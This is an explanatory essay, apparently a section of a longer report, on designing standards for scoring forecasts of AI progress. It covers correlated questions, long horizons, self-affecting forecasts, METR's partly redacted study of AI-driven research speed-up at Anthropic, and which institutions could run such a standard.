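Even with a good plan, one question produces only one outcome. Adding questions helps less than it seems to, because a single advance in training can raise scores in coding, mathematics and computer use at once. Epoch AI found that results on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey were largely correlated, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability.

If $n$ forecast errors are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as uncertain as the average of this many independent errors:

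$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between questions is 0.6, ten questions provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred provide about as much as 1.7, so a forecaster who did well on all hundred may have made only one correct judgment.

Evaluators can choose questions about outcomes with more varied causes, such as revenue, computing power and public opinion. The AI Digest respondents predicted benchmark results better than revenue or public concern, so these outcomes provide separate information. But accuracy about revenue is weak evidence of whether someone can forecast what AI models will be able to do.

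Repeating the same questions every year slowly gives more independent evidence about forecasting ability, but one surprise can affect results in several rounds. A forecaster who underestimates the effect of AI on AI research will probably underestimate it again next year. At the least, a plan should group related questions and give each group one score, so that eight coding benchmarks don't outweigh everything else. It should also require margins of error calculated by group. With only a few groups, those margins will be wide, and evaluators should not name a winner.

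### Horizons of decades

Nobody can wait until 2050 to decide whose forecasts to use in 2027. Evaluators usually use short-run indicators instead, but people who disagree about 2050 may agree about next year. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects human-level AI much later than Lifland does. One crucial disagreement between them is how much can be learned from benchmarks about progress towards human-level AI, so another benchmark record would do little to settle it.

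Indicators are useful only where people with rival views predict different things. Suppose people who expect fast progress give an event an 80% chance and people who expect slow progress give it 20%. If the event happens, it favours the fast view by a factor of four. With chances of 60% and 50%, the factor is only 1.2. Before registering a set of indicators, the organisers could ask each side for its probabilities and keep the questions with the widest gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel already uses questions about time horizons in this way.

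This method assumes that the long-run view implies the short-run prediction, but the connection can be weak. METR's post on limits discusses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in which one setting controls how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes. Changing that setting moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to determine the right value.

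LEAP sometimes uses another approach, intersubjective resolution, which scores people against other forecasters' judgments. This can give an answer within weeks, but it rewards agreement. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons to expect some milestone in 2032 and knows that the panel will say 2050. An honest answer would miss the target by 18 years, so the forecaster would score better by copying the panel. The method could work if the panel is well informed and sees new evidence before it answers, but it can't reveal an error that the whole panel shares.

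A slower alternative is to archive the forecasts with full resolution rules and let someone score them later. The earthquake forecasters' archive shows that stored forecasts stay useful when testing methods improve. For a forecast about 2050, an institution has to survive until then to score it, and the forecasters get no feedback in the meantime. Forecasters should therefore submit a dated update each year, with reasons, so that readers can see whether the forecasts changed when the evidence changed.

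### Forecasts that change what developers do

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI may change the outcome it predicts. If a prominent forecast names a benchmark, developers may work harder on it, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. A warning of dangerously fast progress may persuade developers to slow down, so that the predicted progress does not happen.

Good evidence shows that developers respond to public measures. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. This shows that a well-known benchmark influences developers, but not that a forecast adds to that influence. The effect of warnings is equally hard to isolate. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to improve their models more slowly, and The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports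 that three other companies supported the call. Forecasts were one of many possible influences on these companies.

Sealing a forecast until the deadline, as researchers did with their forecasts of financial bubbles, prevents it from influencing the outcome but also makes it useless as a warning. Evaluators could instead keep the test tasks private, as METR does with some of its own. Developers could then know the forecast but not train on the tasks, although outsiders couldn't check the tasks for faults.

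Conditional forecasts are another option. A forecaster might predict the time horizon "if no leading developer pauses training for more than three months", and the question would be void if one did. But pauses are more likely in some futures than in others. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, developers would pause in 60% of the fast futures, and they would never pause in the slow ones. The chance of fast progress without a pause is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, and the chance of slow progress is 0.5. If no pause occurs, the probability of fast progress is therefore

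$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.5} \approx 29\%$$

A forecaster who says 50% after considering only the technology would score badly over many such questions. The plan should state that the forecast applies only if the condition holds. It should also include a separate question on the probability of a pause, which organisers can score whether or not a pause occurs.

### Evidence held inside companies

Some of the most important quantities are visible only to developers. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company provided scores for unreleased models, data on computing and about 15 staff interviews. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It attributed about 80% of the current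 speed-up to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. The blogger thezvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR submitted about 100 pages and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose what access it had, that there were redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

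In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions. He said the details were commercially sensitive, and that they might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The second reason is serious, since a safety standard that spreads methods for speeding up AI could defeat its own purpose. But Anthropic also benefits from keeping those methods secret, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would have helped a rival.

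The case shows what a forecaster would have needed to specify. thezvi reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's best guess suggests this was too low, but its range extends down to 1.3. Outsiders can't narrow that range without the missing evidence.

A registered question about the pace of AI progress would also have to specify which models count and which years form the baseline, because published estimates depend on both. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company's earlier figure was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. Both figures also depend on earlier growth having been normal, and METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

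Staff surveys are a poor way to measure how much AI raises productivity. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't translate into the same gain for a company. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's sample size and question framing.

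A better arrangement would have the evaluator register the question, the formula and the form of the answer before seeing any data. The company would agree in advance that it could redact the evidence but not the final number. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator's judgment, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements. A second evaluator with the same access could give a separate estimate before the two conferred, though this would take more staff time and increase the risk of leaks. The company could also lodge the full report under seal, to be opened once its contents no longer helped rivals, but that might take years, too late for a forecast that has to be resolved in 2027.

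There are proposals for widening access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists questions about internal AI development that the public needs more evidence on, including how much automation speeds it up. It also suggests how developers could work with METR to supply that evidence. Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi endorses the idea and wants Congress to obtain the full report. A subpoena could overcome a refusal to share, but legislators would then face the same question of what to publish.

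### Who could run a standard

None of these proposals is a standard for scoring forecasts of AI progress, and no such standard seems to exist yet. Each body that might bring people together to write one has something the others lack.

METR has a widely used measure and experience of working inside companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information that was not public. METR also partners with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Running a standard would make METR's measure more influential, but METR would lose some freedom to improve its tests whenever it saw a fault.

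METR's independence has limits too. It takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it relies on them for access and free use of their models. Its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol required approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion based on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

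Research institutes such as the Forecasting Research Institute and Epoch AI already write questions, recruit forecasters and publish results. A shared standard would let them combine their records and ease the shortage of independent outcomes. They would have to stop changing scales and starting values partway through, and have different staff make the forecasts and resolve the questions. They would still be unable to make a developer hand over data.

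A government can, if the law allows it. Governments can also pay for an archive that lasts for decades, and they need to know which warnings deserve attention. But they would risk creating a public record of warnings they had ignored. Their support may change with elections, and in the United States the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. Developers may reasonably worry about how well officials would protect their secrets.

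AI developers hold the best evidence and have the most to lose from disclosing it. Disclosure would give them credibility, which is valuable to a company about to sell shares, as Anthropic was when METR's report appeared. But they could no longer choose which measure to announce. A developer that discloses alone also helps its rivals, so companies have more reason to disclose if the others do so at the same time.

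Dividing the work would avoid some of these conflicts. An institute could register and score the forecasts, an evaluator could run the tests, and a government could secure access to the evidence and keep the sealed records. Developers would supply data and could object to errors before publication, but not to conclusions. This arrangement would be slow to negotiate, but a pilot could start without government or company secrets, using a dozen questions about public models, two registered baselines and a resolver who has made no forecast.
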